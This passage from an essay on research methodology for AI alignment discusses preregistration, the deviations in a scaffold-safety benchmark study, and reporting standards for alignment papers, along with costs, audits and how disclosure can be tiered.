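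However, the equivalence test covered only the average across the benchmarks. The multi-agent scaffold lowered scores on the bias benchmark by 7.6 points but raised them by 4.1 on TruthfulQA and 2.1 on sycophancy. These changes largely cancelled out, so the registered average hid them. The loss on the bias benchmark came from questions where the text gives a clear answer, on which accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. On questions where the right answer is that the text doesn't say, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. The critic seems to have made the models too reluctant to commit to an answer.

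The averages also hide differences between models. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but the share of the time that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

The registered trend test for the fourth hypothesis, that safety falls as scaffolds become more complex, gave a highly significant but misleading result. Scores were almost flat across ordinary prompting, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold, then dropped with map-reduce. That one bad scaffold at the end of the list was enough to produce a significant trend.

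The author had also predicted that scaffolds would make no difference on TruthfulQA, but with map-reduce the score fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. Splitting up a question can plausibly confuse a model, so it would be easy to present this drop as the expected result. Because of the registration, readers know that the author expected no difference.

### The largest effect was not in the plan

The benchmarks for truthfulness, bias and sycophancy are multiple-choice, but the author's trace of what the model received at each step showed that map-reduce passed the answer options to at most 4% of the calls that handled the smaller questions. The author then ran 200 questions with a version of map-reduce that included the options in these calls, which recovered 40% to 91% of the lost score for four models and none of it for Llama 4. Much of the apparent loss of safety was therefore a side effect of how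 the scaffold handled multiple-choice questions.

That led to another experiment, in which five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. The table shows the percentage of safe or correct answers on most of these questions. Differences are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Own words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
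| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

On sycophancy, the difference between multiple-choice and free-form answers is far larger than the average effect of any scaffold. It doesn't show that models are safer when they answer freely, because the scoring changed along with the format. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, while an LLM judge graded the free-form ones, and a lenient judge could produce some of the gap. The samples are also small, with only 30 questions from TruthfulQA.

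None of the four registered hypotheses concerned question format. The author designed this experiment after seeing the earlier results, so it is exploratory, but it may still be the most useful part of the study. The natural next step is to register a prediction about format and test it on new questions, with the same judge grading both kinds of answer.

### What the registration did not prevent

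The author logged departures from the plan and later revised the paper substantially. The table lists some of the most important changes.

| Registered plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| Test sycophancy with a given set of questions | The questions came from a category about models' knowledge of themselves, so the author replaced them with questions that put social pressure on the model |
| Test five models | The author added a sixth before seeing which results belonged to which scaffold |
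| Use a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty | The software couldn't fit the model, so the author used a simpler one that still allows for repeated questions |
| Have an LLM judge identify refusals | An earlier version of the paper used a keyword rule, and the author later returned to the judge |
| Run 1,000 to 2,000 specifications | The author ran a main set of 18 and an exploratory set of 384 |

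A preregistered plan can specify the wrong test, as the sycophancy questions show. Questions about whether a model uses a certain type of architecture don't test whether it flatters people. Keeping them would have followed the plan but produced a meaningless score, so the author was right to replace them.

Adding a model is more worrying in principle, because a researcher could keep adding models until the average came out as desired. Here the author added the model before unblinding and reported that the conclusions were the same with the original five. Readers can check that claim because they know the plan named only five.

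The keyword rule did the most damage, since using it would have changed the findings in four of five cases. It agreed poorly with the judge, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Someone reading only the finished paper could find either method reasonable. The registration showed that the judge was the original choice, which gave the author a reason to go back to it.

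The specification curve could cover only a tiny part of the possible analyses, because the plan listed 29 choices, which together allow about 5.4 billion combinations. In the first version of the main curve, the author also calculated the standard errors as if all the answers were unrelated, although the same questions appeared with every scaffold. This overstated the noise, as an unpaired test does. After the correction, 13 of the 54 comparisons (18 specifications for each of three scaffolds) changed from non-significant to significant, and none changed in the other direction. Eleven of the 13 showed lower safety with ReAct or the multi-agent scaffold, so the mistake had made those two scaffolds look safer than they were.

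Before that correction, the effect of the multi-agent scaffold was significant in 43.5% of the larger curve's specifications, and the effect of map-reduce was significant in all of them. These percentages don't show the direction of the effects. In the main analysis, the multi-agent scaffold lowered the odds of a safe answer by about 5% compared with ordinary prompting.

Some errors had little to do with the plan. An earlier version of the paper put the gap between formats on the bias benchmark at 16.2 points instead of 4.8. The free-answer score was the same in both versions, so the whole change came from the multiple-choice score. In a side experiment, an answer-extraction program mistook the word "I" at the start of a sentence for an answer letter, which created most of a 48-point difference between two software packages. The author found this bug by reading the models' responses, and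 no registration would have caught it.

A follow-up study shows why readers should compare a registration with what the researcher did. It tested whether telling a model to check its answers for bias or misconceptions changes its scores. The author registered it separately, and an earlier version of the paper described it as a confirmatory trial on new questions. The revised version says that all 600 questions were already in the main dataset and that the analysis did not apply the registered tests, and it calls the results descriptive. Strongly worded instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy on the bias benchmark for all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. These results are still interesting, but they are weaker evidence than a registered test on new data would be.

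The log itself also needed checking, because an earlier version recorded that ReAct ran without the three simple tools in the plan, such as a calculator, but according to the revised version the model had them.

### What a reader gains from a visible mess

The registration was still useful because it left a record of these changes. A study with no registration or log can change just as much without leaving any record. Many readers would trust its paper more because it looks tidier, but the tidiness is not evidence that the study changed less.

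When a change is visible, readers can ask whether the researcher knew the results when making it, whether it favoured the conclusion, and whether the original choice gives the same answer. In this study, replacing the statistical model looks harmless because the software problem was unrelated to the direction of the results. The change to the scoring of refusals deserves much more attention because it altered the findings.

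Registration also helps readers decide how much to trust each result. The loss with map-reduce was large in a registered comparison and persisted when Claude Opus 4.6 was removed, so it is well supported for these benchmarks. Its cause is less certain, because passing the answer options along also changed the instructions. The small losses with the other two scaffolds depend on which models are in the sample. The effect of question format came from an unregistered experiment and needs a new test.

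### A template for experiments with AI agents

Vaccaro argues that preregistration should become standard for experiments on the behaviour of AI agents. Vaccaro lists researchers' degrees of freedom in choosing the model, prompt, sampling settings and experimental design, and in processing responses, analysing results and reporting them. Some have no close counterpart in psychology. For example, a researcher can decide how often to retry after a refusal, or how many tokens and tool calls to allow, and a larger allowance can change an agent's strategy as well as its score.

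To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro simulated anchoring, the tendency for someone's estimate to drift towards a number they have just seen. The simulation's 2,430 specifications varied the model family, system prompt, question, anchor size, anchor presentation, and treatment of outliers. Some specifications showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and in others the estimates moved away from the anchor.

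A researcher could pick three models from that set and report that all of them show human-like anchoring. Vaccaro calls this an "illusion of robustness". Agreement between models normally reassures readers, but here the researcher would have selected the models and settings that agree. An alignment paper that shows gains on three model families has the same weakness if the team tried eight and reported only those three.

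Vaccaro's template asks researchers to register:

- the exact version of each model, the sampling settings, and limits on tokens, time and retries
- the full text of every prompt
- how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests, and whether the results influenced the hypotheses
- which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it
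- the judge's version and prompt, if a model grades the answers
- what happens to refused, malformed or filtered responses

The question about pilot tests is the most valuable for alignment research. A team can legitimately try fifteen prompts before registering one, since developing a prompt is part of designing an experiment. But the chosen prompt may be the one that happened to produce the expected result, and readers can't check for this if the plan lists only that prompt.

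The template was designed for behavioural experiments, so a paper on a training method would need a few more entries. The most important are the number of training seeds, the tuning budget for each method, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint.

### Objections

In exploratory work, alignment researchers often don't know which behaviour will change or which measure will detect it, and a strict plan could stop them from following up a surprise. This is a good reason not to preregister every experiment, but an exploratory result still shouldn't be presented as a test. A team can explore freely, choose its most promising finding, and then register one more experiment to check it. The team in the scaffold study didn't have to ignore the effect of question format just because it was missing from the plan.

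The objection that AI models change too quickly is a serious one for registered reports, but much less so for ordinary preregistration. By the time a journal has reviewed a registered report, its models may be outdated or no longer available. Ordinary preregistration requires no reviewers and delays a study only by the time it takes to write the plan. The team can also state in the plan what it will do if a company withdraws a model. Fast change makes it more important to record exact versions. In the scaffold study, the sycophancy answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro actually came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the author excluded them.

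Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers said preregistration made projects longer and more stressful but recommended it overall. The extra work may not be worthwhile for a quick comparison of two prompts, but when a paper asks developers to adopt a new safety method, writing a few pages of plans takes few resources compared with the training runs.

The hardest objection to answer is that a team can run the whole experiment privately, see what works and register the plan afterwards. This is easy in AI research because rerunning an experiment takes few resources. The registry's date shows when the team submitted the plan, but not when it first saw the results.

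Requiring teams to disclose pilot tests helps, because a team that wants to hide them must then make a false statement rather than just omit them. Testing on new data helps more. Suppose the Forthright team tries fifteen equally useless prompts on the same 500 questions, and each measured gain has independent noise of 1.55 points. The best prompt will appear to gain about 2.7 points. If the team preregisters that prompt and reruns it on the same questions, much of the false gain will return. Using new questions will remove the part that arose because the prompt happened to suit the original 500.

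For a training method, the new data should include new training runs. The team could commit to seeds it can't know in advance, such as numbers from a public lottery drawn after the registration date. An outside group could also hold back the test questions until the team has submitted its trained models. These measures would keep an honest team from mistaking a successful trial run for a confirmation, which is probably a more common problem than cheating, though a determined cheat could still train many models and submit the best.

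## What should a paper on an alignment method report?

A paper has to report what the team did, including the attempts it gave up on, because a preregistration records only what the team planned. Few papers seem to do this fully, and most reporting standards don't require it.

### What papers disclose now

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reviewers often classified the same paper differently. On 46 papers they reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.52 across all the questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true share could be somewhat higher or lower, but it is very unlikely to be a majority.

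Those papers introduced benchmarks rather than training methods, and only 8.1% of them were about alignment. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked specifically at alignment papers but covered only ten. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, one met the standard for complete reporting, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the 95% interval for the share with complete reporting is 1.8% to 40.4%. The lack of independent checks is also less serious than it looks, because replications usually appear after the paper they replicate. Navaie is preparing a larger study with at least 30 papers and two coders.

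Published scores often lack the settings needed to rerun the test. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 public results. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, usually the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results published by both the developer and an outside group, the developers gave none of the basic settings, while the outside groups gave 16.6% of them on average.

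None of the benchmark records linked to a preregistration. That doesn't prove that nobody registered a plan, because software fills in the records from sources that may not mention one.

Nobody seems to have counted how many papers on alignment methods use several training seeds, correct for multiple comparisons, or state how many variants they tried. The closest figure for tuning comes from outside alignment, where 46 of 64 papers on LoRA variants presented results under a fixed learning rate.

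### What existing standards require

The machine learning conference NeurIPS has authors complete a checklist that asks whether they report error bars and what variation the bars cover. Authors may answer no if they explain why, and one accepted reason is that error bars would take too much computing. The checklist also asks whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example because of failed runs. A reader could learn from the answer that a team discarded some attempts, but not how many or what they were.

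Two other standards have different purposes. REFORMS, a checklist for scientists who use machine learning in their research, covers how they selected and tuned the model they report. STREAM is for reports on models' dangerous capabilities. Navaie notes that STREAM doesn't address preregistration or independent adversarial testing.

Every Eval Ever is a shared format for storing evaluation results, including results on individual questions. It makes a published run easier to check, but no format can include a run that nobody submitted. Reuel and colleagues use its records in their cards and leave the reporting of pilot runs to preregistration. They worry that evaluators won't use a form that requires details they don't normally publish.

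Li and colleagues, who showed that the evaluation setup can reverse a safety ranking, propose a disclosure template called the GRID card. Their own paper is a good example of disclosure. They separate what they fixed in advance from what they chose later, and they report that they replaced the Llama model they had planned to test with Yi because restricted access to Llama would have made the study harder to reproduce.

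In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST released draft voluntary guidance on benchmark evaluations, which it describes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends considering item-level results alongside averages and calls releasing transcripts an emerging practice. The draft's statistical guidance covers noise from sampled answers and from the choice of questions. That makes sense for testing a finished model, but a paper on a training method could account for both kinds of noise and still report a result that depended on a lucky random seed in training.

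In July 2026, a network of government AI institutes published guidance that comes closer to what alignment papers need. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) tells evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, label each log as a debugging, development or final run, and tune on different questions from those they report results on. It calls tuning on the reported questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes. However, it is mainly for outside evaluators who measure capabilities, and it excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, which many alignment papers rely on.

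As a starting point, the guidance suggests keeping 20–30% of the questions for the final test. With a 500-question benchmark, the final test would have 100 to 150 questions, and the standard error would be roughly double what it would be with all 500. A team with a small benchmark would do better to find new questions for the final test.

The table compares what some of these standards require about discarded attempts. It includes Vaccaro's preregistration template and a code of eight principles that Navaie proposes for alignment research.

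| Standard | Intended for | Discarded attempts |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Conference papers | Whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments |
| Reuel and colleagues' cards | Published benchmark results | Left to preregistration |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Outside evaluators | Settings tried and discarded |
| Vaccaro's template | Experiments on AI agents | Number of prompts and models in pilot tests |
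| Navaie's code | Alignment research | All results, including failures |

### Seven things to report

The failures described so far suggest a short standard for papers on alignment methods. Each paper should report:

1. the main claim, the test behind it, and the other tests in the same family
2. how many variants, benchmarks, prompts, judges and training runs the team tried, including those it dropped
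3. which settings the team searched for its method and for the baseline, and how many runs it spent on each
4. the score of every final training run, with a paired interval for the gain that covers both seeds and questions
5. the result on at least one benchmark that nobody used to develop or choose the method
6. for any claim of no harm, a margin set beforehand and an interval for the change
7. every model's result on every question, with the prompts, scoring rule, judge and software version

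Each item would have exposed a problem from an earlier example.

| Item | Problem it would have exposed |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Forthright's average gain of 1.6 points combined the best variant on each benchmark, so no single model achieved it |
| Everything tried | Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4 |
| Tuning | SimPO came last of 20 losses with untuned settings far from those its inventors recommend |
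| Final runs | DPO scored exactly 51.18% with three supposedly different seeds because of a bug |
| Untouched benchmark | A method closed 70.9% of the headroom on one prompt-injection benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others |
| Margin for harm | A capability check could miss a ten-point loss |
| Results per question | KnowRL's accuracy rose while its number of right answers fell from nine to two |

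In several of these cases, the researchers disclosed the problem themselves, and the standard would make such disclosures routine. It wouldn't reveal that a benchmark measures the wrong thing. A team would also still need a specification curve to find out whether another prompt would reverse its result.

A sensible rule for counting attempts is to include every run whose score the team saw and could have published. This excludes a run that crashed or a quick test of the code on five questions.

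*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, shows how to report many tests. It divides 290 tests into seven families, applies Holm's correction within each, and also reports a correction across all 290. It then says that the correction doesn't account for all the earlier choices of protocol and hypothesis. That disclosure helps readers, though a count of those choices would be better.

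A paper can also have a good reason not to correct for multiple comparisons. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tests whether models pick up traits from data that another model generated. It doesn't correct across the many traits because its claim is about how widely the effect occurs, and it warns readers not to treat any single trait as a significant finding. This approach is consistent as long as the abstract doesn't single out the most striking trait.

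The same paper explains that its five seeds change the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the training examples. The generated training data stay the same, so the error bars don't include any variation from generating a new dataset. Other papers should also state what differs between their runs.

### The baseline needs several runs too

A paper can report several runs of its own method and still treat the baseline's score as if it had no noise. *RealGuard* (2026), which trains models to act as safeguards for other models, uses three seeds for each of three model sizes. Its average scores are 0.96 to 1.76 points higher than those of an earlier method, GuardReasoner, and all three gains are significant after Holm's correction (p = 0.012). But the test treats GuardReasoner's score at each size as a fixed number.

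If GuardReasoner's scores vary between seeds as much as RealGuard's do, the standard error of each gain should be twice as large:

$$\frac{s\sqrt{1+1/3}}{s\sqrt{1/3}}=2$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds. If we keep the same t-test and double the standard error, the corrected p-values rise to 0.048, so the gains would still be significant, but only just. Treating the baseline as fixed is fine for showing that RealGuard beats the released GuardReasoner models, but showing that one training method beats the other requires new runs of both.

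The interval should also be for the difference between the methods. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, two models score 83 and 87 on 100 questions, and their intervals overlap, so there may be no statistical reason to prefer either. That is right in this case, since even an exact paired test couldn't make a four-question gap significant, but on larger benchmarks the intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant.

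### Publishing results without publishing jailbreaks

Full item-level outputs could include working jailbreaks or instructions for making weapons. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models. ISED therefore recommends withholding dangerous material and keeping part of each benchmark private.

A paired test needs only each model's score on each question, with the questions identified by anonymous numbers. A team can publish this data without the questions or answers. For readers who need to see the text, Navaie proposes several levels of access, including redacted releases, controlled access for vetted researchers and delayed publication. The team would have to list what it withheld and why.

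### Forthright fills in the form

Suppose the Forthright team follows its registered plan, tunes the baseline and trains ten new models with each method. It also admits that its first paper left out a fourth variant and four benchmarks. The intervals below use the earlier assumptions about noise, and differences are in percentage points relative to the tuned baseline.

| Item | The team's entry |
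|---|---|
| Main claim | Variant B has a higher average score on three sets of honesty questions; one registered test |
| Everything tried | Four variants, 14 benchmarks, three judge prompts, 35 training runs |
| Tuning | Five learning rates for each method, one run per rate |
| Final runs | Ten per method; gain of 0.6, 95% interval −1.9 to 3.1 |
| Untouched benchmark | 500 new honesty questions; gain of 0.9, 95% interval −2.6 to 4.4 |
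| General knowledge, 2-point margin | 14,000 questions; change of −0.3, 90% interval −1.9 to 1.3 |
| Mathematics, 2-point margin | 500 questions; change of −1.2, 90% interval −4.3 to 1.9 |
| Results per question | Public file with the scores of all 20 final models |

The team can no longer claim that variant B makes models more honest. It can say that an average gain of more than about three points is unlikely, and that any loss in general knowledge is less than two points. The mathematics test was too small to rule out a loss of four points.

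Counting the attempts also makes the first paper's results less impressive. Four variants on 14 benchmarks make 56 comparisons. If Forthright had no effect, about three of these would be false positives at the 5% level. The original table showed only 30 of the 56 comparisons.

The compute time depends mainly on the size of the model. In the subliminal learning study, about 1,094 rounds of data generation, LoRA fine-tuning and evaluation took about 518 hours on consumer graphics cards, or 28 minutes per round. The table uses a rounded figure of half an hour for a small model and an assumed 200 hours for a large one.

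| Stage | Training runs | Small model (GPU-hours) | Large model (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper, including variant D | 5 | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| Tuning | 10 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Final runs | 20 | 10 | 4,000 |
| Total | 35 | 17.5 | 7,000 |

At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $35 for the small model and $14,000 for the large one. Judging 40,000 answers to the honesty questions, at a tenth of a cent each, would add $40. Tuning and repeated training account for nearly all of the extra cost. Counting attempts and publishing the results for each question cost almost nothing, so a team with a very small budget can do both.

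### How much to ask of each paper

A workshop paper with an interesting idea shouldn't need 35 training runs. ISED recommends matching disclosure to the system's potential impact and risk. Navaie sets four levels of requirements, from early exploration to results that justify deployment. Three levels would cover most papers on alignment methods.

| Item | Exploratory workshop paper | Claimed new best method | Result used to justify deployment |
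|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Labelled as exploratory | One registered test | One registered test per safety claim |
| Everything tried | Count | Count | Count, with logs open to an auditor |
| Tuning | Settings used | Equal budgets for method and baseline | Equal budgets for method and baseline |
| Final runs | One is enough | Enough to detect the claimed gain | Tests of the exact model for release |
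| Untouched benchmark | Optional | At least one | At least one, held by an outside group |
| No harm | No claim | Margin set by the team | Margin set by someone outside the team |
| Results per question | Yes | Yes | Yes, with controlled access to dangerous material |

The number of runs behind a claimed new best method should depend on the size of the gain. Under the earlier assumptions about seed noise, a gain of 3.4 points requires about seven runs per method, and a gain of 2 points requires about 17. A much larger gain requires far fewer.

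A company deploys one particular trained model, so it needs thorough tests of that model more than it needs extra seeds, unless it plans to use the method again.

An average score is also not enough at this stage. Navaie argues that a safety researcher learns less from a score of 99.9% than from the 0.1% of cases that failed. Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If a model gives no harmful answer to 3,000 independent prompts, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate of harmful answers is about 0.1%. At that rate, a system that answers millions of similar prompts could produce thousands of harmful answers. Attackers choose their prompts deliberately, so a random sample may understate the danger.

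Navaie would require independent replication or adversarial testing for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures, even before deployment. That is a reasonable condition for relying on the method, but it seems too strict for publishing a paper, since other researchers often need the paper before they can test the method.

### Can small teams afford it?

A strict rule about the number of training runs would favour rich companies, even though an academic group that can afford only four runs of a large model might have a better idea.

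The group can still publish its four runs as an exploratory result. It could also test the method with many seeds on a small model, then train the large model once to see whether the gain is similar in size. This is weaker evidence than repeated runs of the large model, because seed noise can change with model size, but it is much better than a single run with no information about seed noise.

NeurIPS is right to let authors omit error bars when they can't afford the runs. But a paper that cites the cost of more runs should make more modest claims, and shouldn't say in its abstract that it has the best method.

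### Will researchers just tick the boxes?

Reuel and colleagues observe that researchers have not widely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand. Reuel and colleagues fill in most fields of their cards automatically, but the median benchmark record is only 10.7% complete. Much of the missing information was probably never public.

Questions that require a number are harder to answer with boilerplate. "Did you consider the limitations of your study?" can be answered with a standard paragraph, which may be why nine of Navaie's ten papers passed the check on limitations and only one passed the check on complete reporting. "How many models did you train?" requires a count, and software can do much of the counting if the team labels its runs from the start, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends.

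Teams that report every comparison may look worse for it. A paper that reports 56 comparisons seems weaker than one that reports ten and omits the others. If disclosure is voluntary, this will mostly hurt the most careful teams. A conference can reduce the problem by requiring every paper to report how many comparisons were made, and by telling reviewers to treat a missing count as unknown rather than assume there was only one comparison.

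Reviewers would also have to accept papers like the revised Forthright one. If they reject every paper with a modest or null result, the form will give teams a reason to hide their attempts.

### Can anyone check the count?

A reviewer can't tell from a paper alone how many models a team trained, but run logs help. Luo and colleagues found this when they had a language model check AI-generated research for problems such as selective reporting.

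Navaie suggests tamper-evident logs, which show whether someone has altered or deleted an entry. They can't show runs that a team made on another account and never logged. The total computing bill is a partial check, because a team that reports four runs but paid for forty would need to explain the difference. It works better for large models than for small ones, which people can train at home.

A shared evaluation server can count attempts itself. The outside group running it keeps the questions secret, tests the models that teams submit and publishes every score. NIST has launched a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme will initially focus on models that handle images and text, so it isn't yet a general solution for alignment papers.

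A server that scores methods on secret questions must publish every score, as the private testing on Chatbot Arena showed. A team could still run a similar test privately and submit only the method that did best, but that method's score on the secret questions would be a fair measurement. The server should also limit submissions, since teams could otherwise tune their methods to its scores.

Random checks would cover what logs and servers miss. Navaie proposes spot audits and a lottery that selects some claims for independent verification. A conference could pick a few accepted papers at random each year and pay another team to retrain each paper's method and baseline with new seeds. At the assumed prices, computing for the 20 final runs of a paper like Forthright's would cost $8,000 for a large model and $20 for a small one. The researchers' time would be extra and might well cost more than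 the computing.

Checking papers chosen by lottery would also provide an estimate that alignment research lacks of how often claimed gains hold up. If they held up in 15 of 30 randomly chosen papers, the 95% interval for the share among all eligible papers would be about 33% to 67%.
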